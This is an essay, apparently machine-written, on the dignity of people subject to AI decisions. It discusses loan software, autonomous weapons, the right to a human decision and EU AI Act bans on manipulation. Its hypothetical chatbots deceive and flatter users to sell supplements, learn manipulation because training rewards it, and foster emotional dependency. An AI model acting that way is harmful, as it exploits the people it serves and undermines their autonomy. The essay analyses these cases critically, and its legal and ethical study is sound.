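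A machine also cannot answer for what it does. The applicant can ask a loan officer how he could treat her this way, and he has to justify himself or be embarrassed. Software can produce an explanation, but it has nothing to lose if the explanation is bad.

The improved bank can make up for the lack of an answer, because the bank itself can justify the refusal and pay for its errors. The lack of recognition remains, and it is an objection to the machine itself, at least as long as machines feel nothing.

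It is less clear how much this argument proves. An officer who stamps the refusal without looking up has not recognised the applicant either, and a card reader that declines a payment does not insult the customer. We cannot be owed recognition in every transaction that matters to us. Recognition seems more important when the decision is meant to judge the person. The bank's refusal is mostly a financial forecast, but a criminal sentence is how the community tells an offender what it thinks of his conduct, and that message is somewhat hollow when it comes from a system that has no view of his conduct.

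### Changing places

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base the case for human deciders on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be liable to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense swap roles. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her judgement a "there but for the grace of God" quality and makes the verdict a case of citizens governing themselves. This argument does not depend on what machines feel or how well they perform. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that the usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors which machines miss, will weaken as technology improves.

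A language model can describe prison in detail but will never be imprisoned. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accordingly say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility, meaning that those who judge could themselves be judged, makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. This has some plausibility, because if a program reduced the sentence whenever a case met certain conditions, the reduction would look more like a rule the defendant had qualified under than an act of mercy.

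Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, if the point is to restrain judges from cruelty towards people whose fate they will never share, a machine may not need the restraint. Role-reversibility could then be necessary only for human judges. This reply works if role-reversibility is only a safeguard, but less well if being judged by one's equals is valuable in itself, which seems to be the point of the appeal to self-rule.

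It is also unclear how reversible the roles are among humans. A wealthy judge is unlikely to stand trial for shoplifting food. "Some meaningful sense" therefore has to include many improbable role reversals, though the law does apply to the judge, and he knows it.

This argument is an objection to the machine itself, since nothing the improved bank does would put its software in the applicant's position. But it has little force in her case, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson built it around criminal juries, and a bank lending its own money is not a group of citizens governing themselves. A loan officer may well have applied for a loan herself and may be kinder for it, but that hardly shows that the bank must employ her.

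### Contempt

A person who decides someone else's fate stands above them in at least one respect. Shany argues that subjecting people to important automated decisions may therefore suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines rank above humans. Letting people ask a human to review the decision would reaffirm their standing.

This version is not very convincing in the loan case. Drivers obey traffic lights without feeling that the lights outrank them, because they know the lights are a tool. The applicant knows the bank's software is a tool too. She has a better complaint if the contempt comes from the bank, which has decided she is not worth ten minutes of an employee's time.

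Whether the bank has expressed contempt for her depends on how it treats everyone else. If its wealthy customers get a personal manager while she gets an automated message, she can infer something about how the bank sees her. If the chairman's own mortgage application goes through the same software, it is hard to read the procedure as a message about her. A bank might even adopt the software because its officers had been unfairly turning away people like her. Shany also allows that we are in a transitional phase, in which people still see dealing with humans as normal and dealing with AI as exceptional. If that changes, the insult may disappear even if the machines stay the same. The argument from contempt is therefore about how institutions distribute human attention, and it gives no reason to object to a machine that treats everyone alike.

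### Killing by machine

Opponents of automation have pressed the dignity argument hardest against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and Woods reports that thirty countries and 165 non-governmental organisations had called for a ban by the time he wrote. Many of their concerns are about accidents, accountability and the laws of war. The dignity argument is that a machine cannot understand what it does when it kills, so its victim dies as an object that matched a description, with no chance to ask for a review afterwards.

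According to Woods's summary, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects autonomous weapons to cause fewer casualties than soldiers and to follow the laws of war better. They do not get tired or upset, they need no instinct for self-preservation, and they would be more likely than soldiers to report abuses. If he is right, a ban will lead to more deaths, and the people who die also have dignity.

Both sides can cite the aircraft judgment. The Court held that the number of lives saved could not settle the matter. But it objected to killing helpless innocent people on a human order, and it found no violation in killing attackers who could still turn back. By that reasoning, a weapon would treat its targets as objects if it could not recognise surrender, but might not if it could.

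The remaining demand is that whoever kills should understand what killing is. This is the recognition argument again, and it is much more plausible for killing than for a bank's decisions. But artillery crews often don't see the people they kill, so the demand probably has to be that some person deliberated about the deaths. That would rule out weapons that choose their own targets, but not every automated part of an attack.

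### Affection, monitoring and company

Machines may degrade people without deciding anything about them. Suppose the man who asked about supplements has been talking to his chatbot every evening, and it tells him that it missed him. If the company uses the affection to sell him something, the accounts of manipulation apply. If it sells him nothing, one can still object that he receives the signs of being valued although nobody values him. The lack of recognition matters more here than in the loan decision, because a correct refusal is correct whoever issues it, but a large part of what people want from affection is that somebody feels it.

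That does not make every affectionate machine degrading. The man may know exactly what he is talking to and enjoy it as he enjoys a novel. It would be different if a care home bought talking machines to cut the hours its nurses spent with residents. The residents would then have grounds to complain that the care home was treating them with contempt.

With constant monitoring at work, the problem is instead that machines watch people too closely. Solove and Matsumi cite Karen Levy's research on truck driving, where companies use AI to counter drivers' human "weakness" through "constant, intimate, visceral monitoring". Levy describes an invasion of the drivers' work and bodies and an uneasy, confrontational relationship between worker and machine. In its 1969 order, the Court thought it wrong to catalogue a whole person whatever the purpose, which helps explain why such monitoring might be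 degrading even if nobody acts on the data.

A supervisor who sat in the cab all day staring at the driver's eyes would be at least as bad, but no company could afford one for every truck, so in practice the machine makes the treatment possible. Monitoring has some justification, because a driver who falls asleep can kill people. But a device that woke the driver and kept no record would help prevent such deaths with much less intrusion than one that reported every yawn to the employer.

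Shany suggests that human rights law might one day recognise a right to human-to-human interaction. It would extend beyond decisions to, for example, diagnosis by a human doctor, care from a human nurse, lessons from a human tutor or a conversation with a real person at a call centre. His main reason is that human interaction can include empathy, compassion, humour and friendship, and that some people experience the loss of these as dehumanising or as a form of social deprivation. He also argues that the right to know when one is talking to an AI system, which several legal instruments already include, might be meaningless if people could not act on the knowledge, so they should sometimes be able to ask for a human instead.

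He acknowledges that not every preference deserves to become a right, that many people would rather deal with a machine, and that film recommendations are too trivial for human rights law. But a right cannot easily secure empathy or friendship. A patient may be entitled to a human nurse, but the nurse may be overworked and brusque. The proposal is better understood as protecting the chance of human warmth, which leaves open whether that chance is enough to support a legal right.

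### Whether dignity is too vague

The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin would doubt that these arguments need the word "dignity". In *Dignity is a useless concept*, Macklin (2003) argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague restatements of more precise ideas or slogans that add nothing. An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* gives one of her examples. She thinks that people who speak of dignity at the end of life are asking for patients to be able to decide about life-sustaining treatment, and that it would be clearer to say so.

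Her criticism applies easily to software. A designer can implement "let applicants correct their files", but "respect applicants' dignity" gives very little guidance. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) unintentionally illustrate this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI systems with different ethical features, using eleven principles from an earlier review of 84 sets of guidelines. Their table lists more than a dozen terms for justice and fairness, such as equality, remedy and redress, but only the words themselves for dignity and trust.

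The bioethics news site BioEdge reports a reply by the philosopher Linda Barclay, who argues that treating people with dignity is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Hospitals often treat patients as social inferiors, and can do so while asking for consent at every step. A bank could likewise give the applicant accurate information and a free choice while making her feel unworthy of its attention.

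The aircraft case suggests another reason to keep the concept of dignity. The Court used it to rule out killing a hundred passengers to save a thousand people on the ground. Respect for autonomy does not obviously explain why the state may not do this, since everyone involved wants to live. Dignity therefore has some use, but Macklin is right that it is a poor guide to design. It can support a prohibition or explain why a complaint is serious, but engineers will need more specific instructions about data, explanations and staff.

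### Human cruelty and the cost of preferring humans

Comparisons between the bank's software and a human loan officer easily assume an attentive officer, whom the applicant would have been lucky to meet. Barclay quotes research that found the daily dealings of sick, homeless and poor people with other people marked by "rudeness, indifference, condescension, contempt, exclusion and vilification". Woods points out that humans also refuse loans and visas without giving reasons, and that they are better than machines at inventing respectable reasons for a prejudice. A woman ashamed of her debts might find it less humiliating to type them into a form than to explain them to an unsympathetic loan officer.

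This does not count against the arguments about procedure, which apply to human procedures as well. It is a bigger problem for the recognition argument. Humans can recognise one another as persons, but that ability does not help someone whose case is handled by an official who declines to use it, and only a being with that ability can deliberately humiliate someone.

Woods goes further and argues that the preference for humans is often a prejudice, which he calls robophobia, and that it causes deaths. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but he made no comparable change in response to the 1,010 deaths in crashes involving human drivers in the state in 2018. The comparison is loose because very few cars there were self-driving. Woods's medical examples are harder to dismiss. In several studies, patients preferred a human provider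 even after researchers told them the human was less effective. In another, an algorithm found disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients, and Woods attributes the doctors' errors to implicit bias. He also cites evidence that bail algorithms could keep the public as safe as judges do while jailing many fewer people.

Woods thinks such preferences affect other people. He imagines Alfred, who manages a loan portfolio and trusts his own intuition more than his bank's algorithm. Alfred may find this more humane, but if the algorithm is better at identifying who will repay, some applicants will lose loans because of him. The woman in our example could be one of them. Woods concludes that we should use machines wherever they do better than the people they would replace, and sometimes sooner if the machines are improving fast. He rejects a right to have humans do certain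 tasks.

Woods accepts that one might reject a system that saves lives overall but harms a disadvantaged group, that companies may use good algorithms to gain unaccountable power, and that people sometimes trust machines too much. His case is strongest where everyone agrees on what counts as an error, such as a crash or a missed tumour. It is weaker against the dignity arguments, because he says his approach implicitly rejects such claims but mostly does not argue against them. Showing that a dignity constraint leads to more errors does not show that the constraint is mistaken. But few people would keep it however many errors resulted, and Woods makes it difficult to defend a human decider without saying how many additional errors one would accept.

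### What counts as a better decision

Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that machines should take over decisions because people decide badly. They agree that people often decide badly, but argue that machines do a different job rather than the same job with fewer mistakes. They also argue that we cannot call the result better until we know what the decision was for.

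Criminal sentencing is their clearest example. There is a correct answer to whether someone committed a crime, but not to how long he should spend in prison, which depends on what punishment is supposed to achieve. An algorithm can estimate whether he will reoffend, but it cannot settle how much that should matter, and a court with a precise number for one consideration may give too little weight to the others. The estimate is also less reliable than it looks, because whether he reoffends depends partly on the sentence, on what happens to him in prison and on whether anyone gives him a chance afterwards.

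Solove and Matsumi also question the value of consistency, which defenders of algorithms usually count as an advantage. An applicant who meets one biased loan officer may do better with the next, because loan officers differ, whereas biased software can apply the same bias to everyone. In some decisions, such as university admissions, we may want general consistency with exceptions for unusual people, which they describe as a difficult recipe for machines to follow.

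That last claim fits scoring systems better than current language models, which can read a letter about a hospital stay and discuss whether it justifies an exception. Inconsistency between officers is also of doubtful benefit to an applicant who happens to get the worst one. The point about purposes does not depend on the technology, and Woods largely accepts it. He says an algorithm is the wrong choice if we are unwilling to state what a policy is meant to maximise.

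The reply therefore shows that evidence of accuracy can settle only part of the dispute, but it does not show that a machine degrades the people it judges. The bank can check over time whether its software or its officers better forecast whether an applicant will repay. But neither the software nor the officers can use records of past repayments to settle whether the bank should give a second chance to someone who fell behind while she was ill, because that is not a question of forecasting.

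## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

Even if the bank's software forecasts repayment well and its refusal insults nobody, the woman may want a person to consider her case, because she missed payments while in hospital and thinks she deserves a second chance. Whether she has a right to this depends partly on what the right would let her demand, and its supporters have proposed quite different answers.

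### Three versions of the right

*The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three forms:

- a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer
- a right to opt out of machine decision-making in favour of a human
- the complete exclusion of machines from certain kinds of decision

Under a right to contest, the bank could still let its software refuse people. The woman could then take her refusal to an employee with the authority to reverse it. The bank would need reviewers only for applicants who complained, which probably makes this the cheapest version, but applicants would have to start any challenge themselves.

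A right to opt out would let the woman ask, before the software scored her, for a loan officer to assess her application instead. The bank would have to keep officers who can assess a loan from scratch, and she would have to choose without knowing which assessment would go better for her. It is also unclear whether the officer may see the software's score. She may gain little by opting out if he does, but without the score he may forecast less well than the software. The bank might also come to treat opting out as a warning sign, since people who expect a bad score have the most reason to do it.

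Exclusion would forbid the bank to let software decide any loan application. Even applicants who preferred the software would have to see an officer, so this version needs a reason that does not depend on what applicants want. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about juries would provide one for criminal verdicts, because it concerns how citizens govern themselves. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for consumer loans.

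### The case for a new human right

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), Shany writes that human rights differ from ordinary legal rights in that everyone has them, nobody can lose them, and states must protect them, including against companies. Shany thinks a human right to a human decision would have to be a new right, because it is hard to derive from the existing rights to privacy, free expression or due process.

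In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) includes a right to a human decision among seven proposed rights, which he would first develop in a non-binding form. He argues that people whose rights are at stake should be able to refuse automated decisions, because these may be arbitrary, opaque, biased or unreliable, and it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for them. He also bases the right on the loss of human contact and the related dignity arguments, and adds that a machine's authority can shut people out of decisions about their own lives.

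The right would cover decisions with significant effects, such as those on immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment. Software could still be used, since Shany would accept effective human oversight or an accessible appeal, provided that the human reviewer can really reconsider the decision. States could restrict the right by law where necessary and proportionate. For example, people can reasonably expect a machine to calculate their tax or issue a parking ticket, as long as they can appeal.

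Even so, Shany's version is stricter than the European Union's data protection law, which allows solely automated decisions where a contract requires them or where the person has explicitly consented. He finds these exceptions too generous for a human right. The loan case suggests why. A bank could put the consent in its application form, and an applicant who needed the money would sign it.

The argument from quality depends on how good the software is. If the software became fairer and more reliable than the bank's officers, the same concerns would favour using it. Shany allows for this, because his list also includes a right of access to safe and effective AI systems. The two rights are compatible if their purpose is to let people choose who or what decides. But one applicant's choice can burden others, and the most detailed case against the right focuses mainly on this problem.

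### When a decision counts as human

That case comes from the American legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq first argues that it is hard to say what a machine decision is, because people choose the type of model, select and label its training data, set its goal and maintain it afterwards. If any human contribution were enough, the bank would satisfy the right by employing engineers. He concludes that the right is meaningful only if it concerns timing, requiring a person to exercise judgement after the system has classified the individual.

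A loan officer who acts after the software has not necessarily made the decision, because he may simply confirm every score. An officer who can test how the score changes with different information, telephone the applicant and approve the loan despite a poor score has clearly made one. Many arrangements fall in between, such as when an officer may override the score but must justify each override in writing. *The right to human decision* warns that hybrid deciders will make human and automated decisions even harder to tell apart. A reviewer might ask a chatbot to summarise the woman's complaint and draft the reply, and the bank could still call this a human review.

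Shany would treat a recommendation as a decision if people rely on it as one in practice or are likely to follow it routinely. This test depends on what the institution does rather than on who signs the decision, which seems right. But an applicant refused by a bank cannot tell from one letter how often its officers depart from the system's score, so the bank would have to publish that figure. The figure would still be ambiguous, because officers who agree with a very good system 98% of the time may be checking it carefully.

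### Huq's objections

Huq concentrates on state decisions to give or refuse a benefit or to use coercion, where the case for the right seems strongest. He takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. One conscientious person looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her in error. Most people who hear this story will probably think that everyone should have access to such a person. Huq considers four ways to justify that conclusion.

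One argument for a right to a human decision appeals to accuracy. Huq replies that American law does not guarantee anyone a correct decision, only a process that keeps errors acceptably rare. Courts convict some innocent people even when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. He argues that where people and machines can do the same task, machines often make fewer mistakes. In a study he cites of domestic violence cases, replacing judges' decisions with a machine's could have cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence. He takes seriously the concern that errors may fall more heavily on one racial group, but returning to human deciders can leave the same imbalance and add errors overall. These points seem to defeat a general right based on accuracy, but not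 a demand for human deciders wherever the software is worse.

Another argument for the right is that it lets people participate and give reasons, which some value even when it doesn't change the outcome. Huq suspects this is often little more than an aesthetic preference about how to deal with officials. The argument from dignity does not persuade him either, since human officials can also humiliate people. But he admits he cannot fully answer someone who believes the state's legitimacy depends on personal participation.

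Taylor's own complaint is harder to dismiss, because she had information that would have changed the result. Huq offers several replies:

- Reviewers introduce mistakes of their own. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.
- People with false stories appeal too. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and he expects wealth and education to predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do.
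- Where the law lists every relevant fact in advance, a claimant's other reasons make no difference.
- If the software ignores something important, correcting it for everyone is better than correcting it for those who complain.

The point about lists does not apply to Catherine Taylor, who was disputing a fact that the check already covered. Officials can correct the software for everyone only if they learn that it is wrong, and they may learn this from a complaint like hers. Huq accepts that individual cases might help diagnose a faulty system, but he thinks audits would usually be a better use of the money.

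Huq's point about false stories reflects a deeper disagreement with supporters of the right. They tend to think the state owes each person a hearing, whereas he asks what mix of errors the whole system produces. In Nozick's terms, they treat the hearing as a constraint, while he treats accuracy as a goal. His objection is about more than expense. If a reviewer wrongly believes one claimant, the housing may go to her instead of a qualifying family, which also had a claim to a correct decision.

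Others want the state to judge them by their own conduct instead of by statistics about a group, and to give reasons for its decisions. Huq answers the demand for reasons by noting that many official acts come without them, such as street stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. He also argues that designers put reasons into software in advance when they choose its goal and data.

Huq concedes more to the argument for individual treatment. If a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, its owner can guess while out that the screen is blue, and a friend walking past can see that it is. Only the friend's belief depends on the actual colour. This difference matters when a court holds someone responsible for a past act. If it convicts people because of statistics about their group, its verdicts do not depend on what each of them did, so the threat of conviction gives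 them little reason to obey the law. But officials mostly use machine learning to predict the future, and Huq thinks group evidence is acceptable for that. He adds that the interest in deterrence belongs to the state.

That last step seems too quick. A woman who has paid every bill on time but is refused credit because her neighbours default has a complaint of her own, since nothing she did made a difference. But her complaint supports a rule against using the neighbours' records, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

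The remaining justification concerns society as a whole. Machines make power easier to exercise, so human involvement might slow its growth, for instance in the use of lethal drones. Machines also favour large organisations, which have the data and the computers. Huq sympathises with both worries but doubts that individuals could correct an imbalance of power by each claiming a human decision. Online privacy law gives people a similar power to refuse, yet they often give their data away for small rewards. Huq would rather break up concentrations of power directly, though this is surely harder to achieve than a right of appeal.

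### A right to a better machine

Huq would keep machines away from decisions where there is nothing well defined to predict, as critics say of software that rates teachers, and from decisions that are partly ethical. Elsewhere he tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. The system would have to avoid relying on flawed training data, meet the industry's common standards of performance, and respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

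With such a right, the woman could challenge how the bank built and tested its software. If she won, the bank would have to improve it for everyone. If the software passed but still got her case wrong, the right would not help her. Huq accepts this because he thinks an error does not by itself show that anyone has wronged her.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese defends Huq's approach. He argues that anyone who objects to a machine must compare it with the officials it would replace, and that a lower-quality human decision is a strange thing to have a right to. Engineers can in principle correct bias in software mathematically, but bias in people is very hard to remove. He also doubts that the public will always prefer humans, especially if a human decision takes years, and expects that people may eventually demand a right to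 a machine decision. eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are reportedly more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. However, welfare claimants, unlike eBay's customers, usually cannot go elsewhere.

In *Automation Rights* (2024), the American law professor Orly Lobel proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it does better than people. To decide where it does, she would compare the two on present performance, the number of people each can serve, opacity, how easily someone can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. In some circumstances the law would forbid human intervention. A person who wanted a human decision would then have no choice, just as someone who wants a machine decision has none under a rule that excludes machines.

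She finds a precedent in aviation, where international rules require aircraft flying only 1,000 feet apart vertically to be on autopilot. She also cites Colleen Chien's proposal that states use automation to clear the criminal records of everyone eligible, instead of waiting for people to apply. This is an especially good example because automatic clearing helps people who would never have managed the paperwork, and few of them would want to appeal.

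Loan decisions are harder to assess than air traffic control. Everyone agrees that aircraft should not collide, and a collision is obvious. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has only part of the evidence it needs to compare its software with its loan officers. Lobel's duty is also harder to apply to loans because, as Solove and Matsumi point out, people must first agree on what a decision is for.

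### What a challenge is for and what it needs

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) defends an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to audits and other rules for whole systems. In the due process tradition, a hearing can matter because it respects the person and holds those in power accountable to her, as well as because it corrects mistakes. If so, Huq's evidence about error rates cannot settle by itself whether people should have this right, though it does show how much accuracy might be lost by granting a hearing.

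They also describe two choices in designing the right. A law can set out a detailed procedure or only a general standard, and it can offer a procedure alone or also say what would justify changing the decision. If the law gives the woman at the bank a meeting but does not say what would entitle her to the loan, the reviewer can listen to her and refuse again.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which a loan applicant accepts the refusal and asks what she must change to qualify next time. Someone who contests a decision maintains that it was wrong, and "wrong" can mean two things. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not, let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of repayment for people with her characteristics *x*, and suppose the bank lends when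 this probability is above a threshold *τ*.

- The decision is normatively wrong if it does not match *y*, for example if the bank refuses her although she would have repaid.
- It is epistemically wrong if it does not match what *p*(*x*) and the threshold require.

The bank knows neither *y* nor *p*(*x*). It has a model's estimate, which it calculates from a file that may contain mistakes. Say the threshold is 90% and the software puts her at 82%. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead the bank to reverse its refusal by its own standards:

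- **Incorrect information.** The file includes another woman's debt, and without it the estimate rises to 94%.
- **Conflicting models.** Another model with equally good support in the data and in theory puts her at 93%, so the refusal depends on which model the bank happened to pick.
- **Neglected evidence.** She has signed a contract for a much better-paid job, which the file has no place for and which would overturn the decision.

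The usual explanations of software decisions provide none of this. A rejected loan applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income. This helps her see what to change, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. Another method might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her score. That seemingly absurd result suggests that the model makes mistakes on some applicants like her, but her own refusal could still be correct.

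Asking for evidence partly addresses Huq's worry about false stories, because a reviewer who needs a corrected record is harder to fool than one who relies on an impression. But the woman cannot train a rival model, so she would depend on the bank or a regulator to do it. She also cannot prove that she would repay a loan she has not received, whereas a student accused of cheating might be able to produce early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately do not question the bank's own norms, so the evidence they describe would not help her argue that 90% is too strict, or that illness should excuse a missed payment.

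The right to contest a decision can therefore be separated from the right to have a human make it. Once somebody has corrected the file, software can recalculate a score without human judgement. A person can contribute more when the new evidence is of a kind nobody anticipated, and most when the applicant asks for an exception to the bank's rules, provided the reviewer has the authority to grant it.

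### Approval before use

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies assign to them. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human check can make a faulty system look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

Green would make institutions responsible instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically before the agency could adopt the system. A welfare office, for example, would have to show beforehand that caseworkers catch its software's errors, rather than just promise that a caseworker will look at every result.

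This seems a better way to stop a bad system than waiting for its victims to complain. But it would not have helped Catherine Taylor much, because even a system that deserves approval can attach the wrong record to somebody. Green's proposal works best as a check on which systems governments use, alongside some way to correct individual cases.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly concludes that the European right has failed to achieve any of its various purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He would protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, whereas the right has concentrated on putting a human in it. Prior approval and later challenges would both fit this approach.

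### Handing larger decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, think humanity will do so and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

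Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The bank's software falls between the two. Scoring an application is a limited task, but a passenger in a driverless car has chosen to let the software drive. The bank, not the woman, chose to let software decide on her application, and she has to live with the result.

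## Rules against manipulative and degrading AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright because lawmakers consider them too harmful to leave to oversight or appeals. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, says nobody can use these practices without putting fundamental rights at risk. The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the enforcement rules apply. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

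### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets four conditions together:

- Somebody places the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently.
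- The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*, but authorities will presumably use them as a starting point.

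The chatbot that earns a commission on the first of two sleep supplements uses a deceptive technique when it falsely warns that stock will run out tonight. Its one-sided summary of the trials is probably deceptive too, because the guidelines borrow from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the customer's decision. Its flattery is harder to classify. The guidelines describe techniques as manipulative if they are designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Months of compliments fitted to the customer's insecurities might meet that description, though a single compliment hardly would.

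The influence does not have to be hidden. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The Act's preamble also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. Here the law departs from Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence.

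The European Commission would also apply the ban to manipulation that nobody intended, despite the word "purposefully" in the rule. This includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because those techniques earn approval during training. A chatbot that learned to flatter users because flattery increased sales of supplements could therefore fall under the ban. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent harm. Companies will probably rely on this exception often, since almost any habit learned in training could be called incidental.

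The third condition depends on what the man would otherwise have done. If he would have bought the first supplement anyway, the false deadline did not change his decision and the ban does not cover his case. Susser and colleagues would still say that the company manipulated him. Regulators need to show only that the technique is likely to impair the decision of an average person in the targeted group, not that a particular customer changed his mind. If the manipulation is so personalised that the idea of an average target makes little sense, the guidelines allow regulators to consider the individual instead.

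### What the harm threshold leaves out

Most manipulative selling will fail the last condition. If the supplement is harmless, the man loses only what he paid for it. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider the harm's severity, accumulation and duration, as well as how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. A company that tricks a million people out of €20 each therefore seems to stay outside the ban. If the supplement reacts dangerously with a common heart medicine, and the company could have foreseen this, the same false deadline could be illegal.

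Two of the guidelines' examples show how much the ban depends on harm. In one, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, so that some may have heart attacks. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this. In the other, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It bypasses its users' reasoning at least as thoroughly as the first chatbot, but the ban does not apply because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

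The European Commission says the ban is meant to protect human dignity and to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This language comes more or less from Kant, and on a Kantian view the smokers have a complaint even if they live longer. Requiring outcome harm before the ban applies therefore fits awkwardly with a justification based on process harm.

Still, there are reasons for requiring significant harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should interpret Article 5 narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines. A regulator that could ban any misleading compliment would have enormous discretion over what software may say. Other laws also cover less serious cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm, and its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that a product will be available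 only for a very limited time. The supplement company's false deadline would therefore be illegal, though not under the AI Act.

The gap is wider where nobody is selling anything. For example, a chatbot might exploit a user's guilt until he breaks off contact with his brother. Consumer law was not written for such cases, and significant harm would be hard to prove. Shany's proposed right to protection from algorithmic manipulation would cover them more easily. The University of Oxford's *AI Bill of Human rights* summarises the right as a rule that AI systems must not steer people in ways that undermine autonomy, dignity or rational deliberation, and the summary includes no minimum level of harm.

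### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the vulnerability already makes such decisions harder. The European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble.

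The man with the supplements would probably not qualify, even if the chatbot played on his fear of ageing. The age condition protects children, and older people whose cognitive capacities may have declined, so it does not cover a healthy man of fifty who worries about getting old. Loneliness does not count either. Under the guidelines, it is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). He would have a better case if he were deeply in debt and the chatbot sold him a costly subscription by promising that better sleep would get him a job.

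The exclusion of loneliness matters most for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. According to the guidelines, a companion that seems human and keeps users engaged is lawful unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. One that makes people emotionally dependent, and so puts them at risk of suicide, may be illegal. Many products will fall between these examples, and a company may not learn whether its own product is legal until users have become attached to it.

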